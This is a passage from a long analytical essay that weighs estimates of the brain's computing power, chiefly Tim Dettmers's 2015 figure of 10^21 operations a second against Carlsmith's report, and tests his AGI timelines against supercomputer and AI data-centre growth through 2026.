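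The researchers used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They activated its synapses in random patterns, then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire. The successful network had seven layers, each with 128 channels, where a channel is the output of one filter. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it would rate the one with the spike as more likely to contain one about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, a version of this work published in *Neuron* in 2021, puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers and reports that the network performed well on input far outside the range of its training.

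Nearly all of this depth is due to NMDA receptors. These open fully only when a signalling molecule has bound to them and the voltage around them has already risen, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to copy it. In a 2019 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues also found that a single unit could copy an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple textbook model that adds up its input and fires at a threshold.

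Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network uses, and Beniaguev told him that the result looked about right. The same arithmetic gives a total for the brain:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| First layer: 1,278 synaptic inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels | 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond |
| Six further layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 | 3.4 million multiplications per millisecond |
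| One neuron, counting each multiplication and the addition after it | 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s |
| 86 billion neurons | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

This is about one and a half times Dettmers's figure. Carlsmith, who rounded up to 100 billion neurons, got 2 × 10^21. The simulated cell may have been too simple, since human pyramidal neurons are harder for deep networks to imitate than rat neurons, according to the 2025 review. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* suggested thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks themselves. Dettmers had written something very similar in 2015.

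The multiplication treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, although more than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells with about 15 inputs each. Counting only the quarter of neurons in the cerebrum lowers the total to about 4 × 10^20. That is still close to the 2.7 × 10^20 that Dettmers's formula gives for the cerebrum, so the choice of cell does not invalidate the result.

### Copying a neuron and doing its job

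The two totals agree mostly because both come from convolutions. In the first layer of the copying network, every channel has its own weight for every synapse at each of 35 time steps, so one synapse accounts for 4,480 multiplications per millisecond, even when it is silent. Dettmers's formula likewise multiplied the number of synapses by the numbers of branches and time steps. Both totals are large because of how they were calculated, and nobody has shown that the neuron does a corresponding amount of computation.

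The integrate-and-fire neuron makes this easier to see, because the computation it actually requires is easy to count. If the single unit that copied it also took in 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, it would perform about 45,000 multiplications per millisecond, or 90 million FLOP/s. Running the integrate-and-fire model directly takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, by a count that Carlsmith takes from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, plus an addition for each incoming signal. The copy would need thousands of times as much computation as the original.

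On the same assumption, the one-layer network that copied the cell without NMDA receptors would still imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, because most of the multiplications are in the first layer. Removing the receptors makes the neuron much simpler but hardly changes the total, so the number of layers is a more informative measure of how complicated the neuron's behaviour is than the FLOP/s figure.

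Establishing a lower bound requires showing that no method needs less compute. Beniaguev and colleagues instead called their measure an upper bound, thought that a much smaller network might do as well, and released their data so that others could look for one. Their own network already ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied. Using that ratio, Carlsmith very roughly estimated that running such a simulation for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. Treating the simulation's compute as a lower bound would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand, since the network did the same job with less.

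The computation needed to copy a neuron is also a poor estimate of the computation needed to do its job, because the tasks differ. The network had to match the voltage closely and place each spike to the millisecond. A real neuron often responds differently when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, and Carlsmith guesses that in many contexts only its firing rate matters. Researchers have a good idea of what job a few neurons do. One of these, which helps locusts avoid collisions, appears to use intricate electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add, all of which a computer can do directly.

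Carlsmith also notes that something that takes a powerful computer to predict cannot necessarily do what that computer can do. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot be used for the supercomputer's other tasks. A test proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues would avoid this problem by trying to teach a living layer 5 neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons have the powers of deep networks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

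The figure could also be too low, because the copying network does not learn as a neuron does and leaves out signals that travel outside synapses. The computation it requires is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the computation needed to reproduce a neuron.

### The case that dendrites are essential

A defender of Dettmers can accept all this and still make a serious case that simple units leave out something the brain depends on. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* calls dendrites "computational devices in their own right", and describes the neuron's output spike as the last step in a series of nonlinear operations, most of which happen before the signal reaches the cell body. In living animals, Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They thought dendritic spikes might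 account for most of the brain's energy use. Energy is scarce, so if this is right, the spikes are probably doing something important.

Dendrites may be important for learning. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built a network whose neurons received sensory input and feedback in separate compartments, as pyramidal neurons do. The separation let neurons in different layers coordinate changes to their synapses, and the network learned to categorise images better than one with a single layer. In *Tuft dendrite spikes are accompanied by selective input from distinct functional networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) found that spikes in different dendrites coincide with activity in specific brain networks. They suggest that flexible behaviour and learning may depend on this.

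It is not certain how much of this processing reaches the cell body. In simulations, *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (2025) found that a dendrite could respond strongly to a particular sequence of inputs while the cell body responded only slightly. With denser connections and ten times the background activity, the cell body's response to that sequence barely differed from its response to others. Even so, a brain without active dendrites would probably work much worse.

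These findings don't show that a machine needs dendrites. The network that copied the layer 5 cell used only simple units, so simple units can reproduce the dendrites' effect on the cell's output, with some extra computation. Guerguiev and colleagues wanted to explain how a brain could coordinate learning across layers. Software does this without dendrites, by calculating each weight's share of the error directly. The remaining question is how many operations dendrites add.

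Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that nonlinear steps in a dendrite can add only a limited amount of computation because the dendrite has the shape of a tree. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 operations, and the nonlinear step at the cell body takes another 10, on a generous estimate. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises from 1,010 operations to 1,120. A tree cannot have more such steps than it has inputs, so on these figures the increase cannot exceed about elevenfold. Dettmers multiplied by the number of branches, 250, whereas Amodei added a small number of operations for each branch.

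Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument persuasive, and one did not. Carlsmith also acknowledged a gap in it. If a program does no work for silent synapses but has to recalculate every dendritic branch each millisecond, dendrites could increase the computation it needs a hundredfold or a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase on 10^15 FLOP/s, the top of his simplest estimate for synapses, gives 10^18 FLOP/s, which is well above the figure Kurzweil gave in 2001 and a thousandth of Dettmers's.

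### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most thorough attempt to put all this evidence together. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. His question was how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform, given the right software. He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
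- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method sets a ceiling from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit.
- The communication method starts from the brain's capacity to move information around. AI Impacts got between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way, but Carlsmith did not vet the result.

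He relied most on the mechanistic method. Its main calculation resembles Kurzweil's, with a much lower firing rate and an allowance for complexity at the synapse:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Neurons fire at this low rate mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. By one calculation, if neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

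Carlsmith then estimated the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires, which depends on the model used. The estimate for the whole brain is about 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple function in an artificial unit, 10^15 with Izhikevich's compact model of a spiking neuron, and 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane. He thought 10^17 was already more than the brain's tasks require and used it as his upper figure. He expected learning to add comparatively little, and several experts put the increase at about a factor of two.

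The copying network, at 10^21, fell outside this range. He gave it limited weight because it came from a single unpublished study, a smaller network might do the same job, and it aimed at very precise prediction. The study was published in 2021, but the other two reasons still apply. He called dendritic computation probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

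Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Dettmers had presented 1.075 × 10^21 as a minimum, so Carlsmith's estimate implies less than a 10% chance that Dettmers was right. Carlsmith listed Dettmers's figure in a survey of earlier estimates but did not rebut his post. He noted in the survey that he generally went on to examine the estimates most worth taking seriously, and his discussion of dendrites focuses on the copying network instead of the post.

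These probabilities are one person's judgement. Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. But he did take dendrites into account. He considered the best evidence for a total like Dettmers's and found it too weak to change his central estimate.

### Whether the estimates rose

His survey also makes it possible to compare estimates from before and after 2015. Besides Dettmers's, it includes figures from the philosopher Paul Thagard, the physicists Jack Tuszynski and Max Tegmark, and the engineers Rahul Sarpeshkar and Eric Drexler:

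| Estimate | Operations a second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thagard, 2002 | 10^21 | Proteins in the brain's neurons |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 10^21 | Microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | At least 6 × 10^16 | Synapses, learning and firing decisions |
| Dettmers, 2015 | At least 1.075 × 10^21 | Convolution in dendrites |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | Signals at synapses |
| Drexler, 2019 | 10^15 | Deep-learning systems compared with brain functions |
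| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | Mostly signals at synapses and firing decisions |

The estimates measure different things and the sample is small, but it contains no sign of an upward trend. Two estimates of 10^21 were published years before Dettmers wrote, and the ones after his in the table are lower. The most striking increase in the survey came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led large brain-simulation projects. In 2012 he estimated that a very detailed simulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and in 2018 he gave about 4 × 10^29. The second figure was for simulating the brain's molecules in real time, so the increase reflects a more detailed simulation, not a higher estimate of what intelligence requires.

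The evidence since 2020 supports Dettmers more on the biology than on the number. Researchers found that human dendrites have abilities nobody knew about in 2015, and a leading journal published the copying experiment. Someone who wanted to defend a total above 10^21 could get one by scaling up from human neurons. But Byrnes's note of December 2025 shows that he had not softened his criticism of the 10^21 figure.

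Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons to add anything, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want strong reasons to leave anything out. Dettmers was in the second group, so he thought each new dendritic mechanism raised the estimate. Someone who starts from simple models would want to see a task that the brain can do but that a machine without the mechanism can't do with any reasonable amount of computation. None of the dendrite experiments tested whether such a task exists.

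## From 10^21 operations to dates between 2037 and 2100

To turn his estimate into a date, Dettmers needed to know how fast computers were and how quickly they were getting faster. He tried several growth rates, which gave dates more than forty years apart.

For the starting speed, Dettmers turned to the TOP500, a list that ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark that times calculations on large, dense grids of numbers. He thought LINPACK overstated the performance of machines that did badly at real work. He said the leader at the time, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about a third of its capacity because its electricity cost too much and its custom hardware needed software that would take years to write. He preferred HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient), a newer benchmark in which a machine spends far more of its time moving data. Tianhe-2 scored 0.58 petaFLOP/s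 on HPCG, or 5.8 × 10^14 operations a second.

### Twenty-one doublings

Dividing the brain's 1.075 × 10^21 operations a second by Tianhe-2's speed gives about 1.85 million, which is 2 multiplied by itself nearly 21 times. Computers would therefore have to double in speed 21 times. Dettmers gave three dates for this:

| Time per doubling | Where he got it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | "Moore's Law" | 2037 |
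| 1.8 years | Growth over the previous 60 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | An allowance for problems with memory, networks, power and transistors | 2078 |

Counting from 2015, the last two dates follow from their doubling times, but the first, 2037, does not match its label of Moore's law. Moore's law usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, 21 doublings would end in about 2057, later than Dettmers's middle date. Reaching 2037 takes almost one doubling a year. In his conclusion he attributed 2037 to "current rates of growth" instead, but he had just argued that growth was slowing.

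He leaned towards the slow end. Network bandwidth doubled about every three years, and he expected it to become the main bottleneck, so he thought 2078 might be quite accurate. He considered dates after 2080 more realistic "when all evidence is taken into account", and thought a date beyond 2100 would not be far off. He went past 2078 because he expected deep learning to run more slowly than HPCG and believed the brain does more than he had counted. At three years per doubling, moving the date from 2078 to 2100 requires a further factor of about 160. He did not estimate the size of either effect, so the reader cannot tell whether their combined effect is that large or much smaller.

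He was firmer in the comments, where he told a reader that one could hope for artificial general intelligence (AGI, his term for human-level AI) in 100 years if progress was good and exponential, and "not any earlier really". He thought it would take much longer. That puts the earliest date at about 2115, although the calculation in the post allowed for brain-like hardware in 2037.

### How much the dates depend on 10^21

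Byrnes's corrections to the formula made the total about 50,000 times smaller. That removes 15.6 of the 21 doublings. Other estimates remove more or fewer, including one that a reader of the post, Valentino Zocca, attributed to a talk by Yann LeCun, who put the brain at roughly 10^18 to 10^20 operations a second. Counting back from Dettmers's own dates gives:

| Operations a second required | 1 year per doubling | 1.8 years | 3 years |
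|---|---|---|---|
| 1.075 × 10^21, Dettmers | 2037 | 2053 | 2078 |
| 10^20, top of LeCun's range | 2034 | 2047 | 2068 |
| 10^18, bottom of LeCun's range | 2027 | 2035 | 2048 |
| 2.15 × 10^16, Dettmers divided by 50,000 | 2021 | 2025 | 2031 |
| 10^15, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not enough | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |

The fourth row serves here only to test the dates, and Byrnes did not offer it as an estimate of what the brain needs. It happens to be almost the same as Kurzweil's 2001 figure.

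Kurzweil had argued that errors of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computation would move his dates by only a few years. That is reasonable if computing power doubles every year, since a factor of 50,000 then adds 16 years. If it doubles every three years, the same factor adds 47 years, enough to move a forecast from 2031 to 2078. Slower growth therefore makes the date more sensitive to the brain estimate. Dettmers's late dates depend on both his slow growth rate and his very high estimate. With Carlsmith's figure, the doubling time hardly matters, because Tianhe-2 was already within one doubling of it.

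### The forecast on his own benchmark

LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads the June 2026 list, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), with 22.00 petaFLOP/s. El Capitan in the United States is second with 17.41, and Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith cited in 2020, is still third with 16.00. LineShine kept first place with the same score in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

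The HPCG record rose from 0.58 to 22.00 petaFLOP/s in eleven years, a 38-fold increase, or a little over five doublings. Doubling every year would have taken it to about 1,200 petaFLOP/s by mid-2026. Dettmers's doubling time of 1.8 years would have taken it to 40, and his doubling time of three years to about 7. The actual figure falls between the last two. If HPCG speeds keep doubling every 2.1 years, they will reach 10^21 FLOP/s in about 2059.

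Dettmers forecast supercomputer performance rather well on the benchmark he picked. The fastest machine is still almost 49,000 times too slow for his requirement, and nothing on the list rules out 2053 or 2078. The forecast is therefore unresolved on this measure, though its later dates look more plausible than 2037. El Capitan fell short of the smaller requirement in the table, 2.15 × 10^16, but LineShine exceeded it by about 2% in June 2026.

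However, HPCG probably no longer tracks the computers that matter for AI. Only 27 new machines joined the November list, the fewest in its history. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the organisers say that technical progress has not slowed, but that companies building AI data centres are buying up the memory and other components. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* puts the combined LINPACK speed of all 500 machines at 19.57 exaFLOP/s (1.957 × 10^19), up only 4.4% in six months. At that pace, the total would take about eight years to double.

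### The forecast against AI data centres

Dettmers was certain that human-level AI would involve something similar to deep learning, so on his view the relevant speed is how fast a machine can run deep learning. He used the HPCG benchmark to estimate that speed, but believed it gave a dramatic overestimate because deep learning needs so much communication between chips.

It now looks as though HPCG underestimates the speed instead. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on LINPACK, according to TOP500, but only 0.8% on HPCG. State-of-the-art AI training often uses about 20% of what the hardware can do, according to Plushcap's *Research POV*, a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Dan Fu. HPCG scores lower because it works on grids of numbers that are mostly zeros, so the machine uses each number only once or twice after fetching it from memory. Deep learning multiplies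 large dense grids, as LINPACK does, and can use each number many times before fetching another.

LINPACK and HPCG also measure performance at 64-bit precision, whereas AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips can multiply much faster. Dettmers's comparison between neurons and convolutional networks does not require 64 bits. Dettmers later became an expert in low-precision methods, and he says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now implement his findings.

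The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other records, and expresses it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. That peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about twice as much in 8-bit, and less than a tenth as much in 64-bit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. ITPro gives Epoch's figures for November 2026. Multiplying chips by speed gives these totals:

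| Data centres | H100-equivalents | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | At 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, as projected for 2026 | 1.4 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene together | 2.12 million | 2.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| All 96 sites that Epoch tracks | 15.8 million | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^21 |

The peak speed of a single site has very probably passed 1.075 × 10^21 operations per second. Reaching that speed at 16 bits takes about 1.09 million H100-equivalents, and the larger of the two leading sites must have more than that unless the two are almost exactly the same size. At 8 bits, the larger site exceeds that speed even if they are the same size.

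No single site has yet sustained 10^21 operations per second. Colossus 2, running at 20% of its peak speed, would be about four times too slow, and would need roughly 5.4 million H100-equivalents to reach the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the two further doublings needed would take until early 2028. Even if growth slowed to one doubling every five years, a site would reach the threshold before 2037.

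These figures are outside estimates, and the conversion of newer chips into H100-equivalents depends somewhat on the precision used. A data centre is also not necessarily one computer, since Epoch AI notes that the buildings on a site may not be networked together. Neither the total for all 96 sites nor the total for a company is the speed of one machine. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* credits OpenAI with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across its data centres, enough to exceed 10^21 operations per second at peak, but no single model has had the use of them all.

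The accuracy of the hardware forecast therefore depends on how speed is measured. On HPCG, the forecast is unresolved and roughly on course. On peak 16-bit speed, the dates of 2053 and later are almost certainly wrong by decades. On sustained deep-learning speed, which is closest to what Dettmers was trying to estimate, those dates are failing, and only a near-halt in data-centre construction could still make them right. The 2037 date holds up better because he offered it as a possibility, and the hardware will merely have arrived early.

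None of this shows whether Dettmers was right about the brain. A cluster that sustained 10^21 operations a second in 2028 would refute a date of 2078 for such a cluster, but it would not show that human-level AI needs 10^21 or that 10^21 is enough. If the cluster failed to produce human-level AI, a defender could say that Dettmers had always called the figure a lower bound, and a critic could say that the software was missing.

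### The warnings about memory, networks, power and transistors

Dettmers justified the slow growth rate by citing four physical problems. He was right about much of this, but his forecast for AI hardware was still wrong.

He said that memory had become the main constraint because moving data to a processor already took longer than calculating with it. Stacking memory in layers would help once, he said, but engineers had no further improvement planned. The HPCG results support his claim about the constraint, since El Capitan is about four times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 9% faster on HPCG. Ten years later he still named high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked, as one of the improvements that had kept AI chips advancing and that engineers could not repeat.

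In 2015 the best network links had just reached 100 gigabits a second, and Dettmers expected no further milestone for quite a while. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine on the 2026 list built from Nvidia's AI chips, uses 400-gigabit links. Link speed therefore doubled twice in eleven years, while his rate of one doubling every three years would have produced nearly four. Designers partly compensate by using several links in parallel, as Germany's JUPITER Booster does with four. He was right that networks would lag, but he may have been too optimistic about how fast they would improve.

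From this he wrongly concluded that if the network is too slow, deep learning eventually gets slower as more computers are added. The leading site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and now has more than a million, and operators would probably not have kept buying chips if the extra ones slowed them down. Engineers have found ways to keep the chips busy, for instance by letting them calculate while data is still on its way. Poor networks probably account for some of the 80% of peak performance that training leaves unused.

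Dettmers called power "the biggest hurdle of them all." Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year, and he doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer. As he expected, supercomputer builders have limited power use. LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts and El Capitan 29.69, both less than double Tianhe-2's draw, so nearly all the extra speed at the top of the list has come from efficiency.

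Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so the two rates together imply that computing per watt doubles only about every two years and that most of the growth has come from using more electricity. Dettmers was right that efficiency would improve gradually. He ended his discussion of computing growth by asking whether we were prepared to pay the costs, and AI companies evidently were. His error was mainly economic, and it was understandable in 2015, when no deep learning product earned enough to pay for such a site.

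His last warning was that transistors would be little more than a handful of atoms across from around 2025, and that growth might slow from there. Growth in computing capacity did not slow in 2025 or 2026, but that is weak evidence about transistors, because companies can add capacity by buying more chips. The worldwide shortage of components also makes the TOP500 harder to interpret, since a slow year may reflect who is buying. The warning is unresolved, and his wording ("may slow") makes it hard to refute.

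### 2020: impossible on classical computers

Five years after the post, Dettmers was a doctoral student and a visiting researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, working on very large language models. In a forum discussion of forecasts, under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that his opinion had not changed and that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers". This was in fact a stronger claim than he had made in 2015, when he thought a supercomputer could match the brain's operations by 2037 if growth continued.

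His new argument was mostly about the limits of chips. Nobody can build a structure smaller than an atom, a given area can shed only so much heat, printing finer patterns produces more defects, and the fast memory on a chip gets slower as it gets larger. He argued that adding more chips does not help for long, because signals cannot travel faster than light and a cluster beyond a certain size loses processing power. He had seen cases where doubling the number of chips doubled the training time. He expected all these limits to constrain progress within a couple of years, leaving machines "very, very far short" of human processing. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. But he added that better-designed networks, such as those that activate only some parts for each input, might give one or two more.

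His claim is hard to score because he did not say what he was measuring. If he meant the hardware available to one project, it has already grown by two orders of magnitude. In 2020, a data centre with 100,000 V100s, the chip that Carlsmith put at 10^14 FLOP/s, would have peaked at about 10^19 FLOP/s, and it would have been much larger than any machine then used for AI. Colossus 2, at its projected size, would be about 140 times faster than that. If he meant how capable the resulting models would be, hardware figures can't show whether he was right.

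Neurons still mattered to this version of the argument in two ways. Dettmers said that the brain packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, on about 20 watts, and that silicon arranged so densely would overheat. He also rejected growing a brain biologically, because engineers would have to understand and coordinate its proteins from scratch, and their instruments are too large to measure so many tiny, closely packed parts. Both points are about replicating a brain in something like a brain's volume, and a machine that fills several buildings does not have to be that dense. The claim that classical computers must fall far short of human processing still depends on a very high estimate of what the brain does, and he referred back to the 2015 post instead of giving a new one. A single H100 at peak already comes close to Carlsmith's central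 estimate of 10^15 operations per second.

He left open the possibility of using quantum computers, which exploit the behaviour of very small systems to do some calculations faster than ordinary machines can. He thought they were improving double exponentially, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself keeps rising. Their usefulness for AI depended on how fast the resources needed to correct their errors grew. If those also grew exponentially, which he said the data then suggested, quantum computers would be useless for AI. If they grew more slowly, quantum computers would overtake classical computers in 2035 and be unbelievably more powerful by 2037. Even then, he worried that nobody could supply them with data quickly enough.

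Dettmers therefore placed his main chance of AGI in 2035 to 2037 and none afterwards. When a friend suggested putting the remaining probability after 2100, he redrew his graph that way. His "after 2100" meant "never", which matters when averaging his forecast with others. The quantum route is unresolved because its dates are still almost a decade away. It is also unrelated to how neurons work, since Dettmers said that, as far as he knew, the brain does not use quantum computing in this way.

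### 2025: the argument without the neurons

On 10 December 2025 Dettmers, by then a professor, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. In a post the following month, he disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text from his dictation, and that he had then edited the result. He regards the content as his own, so it is fair to attribute the arguments to him, though perhaps not every phrase.

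The essay starts from the principle that computation is physical. A useful computer has to bring information together from different places and then calculate with it. Smaller transistors keep making the calculation more efficient but help much less with moving the information, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. This is why a processor has a small, fast memory next to its core and larger, slower ones further away, although all of them use the same technology. Most of a modern chip's area now goes to memory. He writes that a company could easily build a chip with a peak of 10 exaFLOP/s but could not supply it with data. The 2015 post contains a similar complaint about LINPACK.

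He then argues that linear progress needs exponential resources. For years, exponential improvement in GPUs (graphics processors, the chips behind most AI) supplied them. Dettmers holds that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that every change since has been a feature engineers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, high-bandwidth memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. After 4-bit arithmetic, there is little precision left to remove. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and saw "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

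The list of one-off features is a strong part of the essay because it explains how AI hardware could advance so quickly while transistors improved slowly, and why that might not continue. It is also a reason to distrust the forecast, because an engineer in 2015 could have said that every known trick would soon be exhausted. In effect Dettmers did say so, before most of these features had come into use for AI. His claim about scaling will remain unresolved until the end of 2027. The first of his two years is nearly over, and data centres have kept growing at the pace Epoch reported, but he never denied that companies could build bigger ones for a while, and said only that these would soon cost too much for what they delivered.

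Dettmers's essay discusses biology only once, when he says that the number of neurons in a primate can be predicted with 99% accuracy from the calories it eats. He says humans raised their limit by cooking, then reached another because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not absorb enough for both if they were larger. He takes this to show that human intelligence is at a physical boundary, and adds that digital computers are close to the same limits. The essay gives no figure for the brain's operations, does not mention dendrites, and names no year in which hardware will catch up with the brain.

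Dettmers's step from brains to computers is only an analogy, and it has the same weakness as his 2015 argument from diet. From the facts about primates alone, one would expect anyone who can supply more energy to get more intelligence. Dettmers needs his claims about chips to rule that out, and those claims do not depend on neurons being complex. The essay also requires AGI to perform physical work, which the 2015 forecast did not, so the two forecasts differ in more than their dates.

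### Dan Fu's reply

Fu, an assistant professor at UC San Diego who also leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered within a week in a post titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers vastly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together would increase performance another tenfold. The 20% figure for training comes from this argument. The two men then debated on a podcast. According to the description of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers emphasized the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, while Fu emphasized the performance that goes unused.

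Dettmers and Fu agree on more than their titles suggest. Chips are underused partly because they have to wait for data, so the idle 80% partly reflects the bottleneck Dettmers describes. They disagree about how much of that capacity engineers can recover. Perfect use of existing hardware would give at most a fivefold gain, or a little over two doublings, so Fu's tenfold gain also needs new designs that suit the software better. At the recent pace of data-centre construction, a tenfold gain equals about two years of growth, so it would postpone a physical limit but not remove it.

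Even the fivefold gain would be enough for the older forecast. With the chips projected for 2026, Colossus 2 would sustain more than 10^21 operations a second if it could run at its full 16-bit peak. Dettmers's reply in the debate was about the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by separating memory from the processor in ordinary computers. He has held the same position on that point since 2015.

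## Forecasts based on how long the brain would take to understand or copy

Some researchers expected human-level AI to arrive late, however fast hardware improved, because they thought engineers would have to wait for advances in neuroscience. Such forecasts require some idea of how quickly understanding of the brain will grow, and a reason to think that AI depends on that understanding. Because they do not need an estimate of how many operations the brain performs, the errors in Dettmers's arithmetic do not affect them.

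### The complexity brake

The best-known forecast of this kind is "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Allen co-founded Microsoft and also founded research institutes for brain science and AI, and Greaves was his colleague. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected machines to be far more intelligent than all of humanity combined by about 2045. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a technology writer who sided with Allen, quotes much of their case. Their main objection was that running existing programs faster would not produce a singularity, so someone would have to write much smarter ones.

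AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible routes to that software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

Allen and Greaves thought that a "complexity brake" slows the science, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They believed that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular function. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their statement that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look. In their view, major discoveries, such as the lasting strengthening of synapses through use, had come irregularly and showed no sign of speeding up. They expected the brake to release one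 day, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics, but not in the foreseeable future.

Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows how the parts fit together but not how each one behaves. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that Allen and Greaves compared this to simulating a bird in flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. The comparison works for copying a brain but is less relevant to AI in general, because people built aircraft without simulating birds.

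Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers had gone about building a mind from scratch in the wrong order. Children learn about the world in general and then add specific knowledge, whereas researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and tried to combine them. Allen and Greaves saw some promise in Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy, but they expected AI to need many more discoveries, including "some new Nobel-quality theories". They concluded that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

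The 2100 date does not follow from the argument. The complexity brake might explain why 2045 is too early, but Allen and Greaves did not estimate how strong it is or how much understanding is still missing, and both figures are needed to get from 2045 to 2100. AI Impacts similarly argued that judging whether either field would reach its goal by a given year requires comparable measures of past achievements and rates of progress. Readers can recalculate Dettmers's dates with a different doubling time, but Allen and Greaves gave no figures to adjust.

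### Kurzweil's answer

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book, since the article cited only his 2001 essay. Kurzweil planned to get the software from brain scans, one of the routes that Allen and Greaves expected to be slow.

Kurzweil made a more substantial argument about complexity in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to another critic. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes because so much of it repeats. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, and he expected the brain's methods to become clear within a couple of decades.

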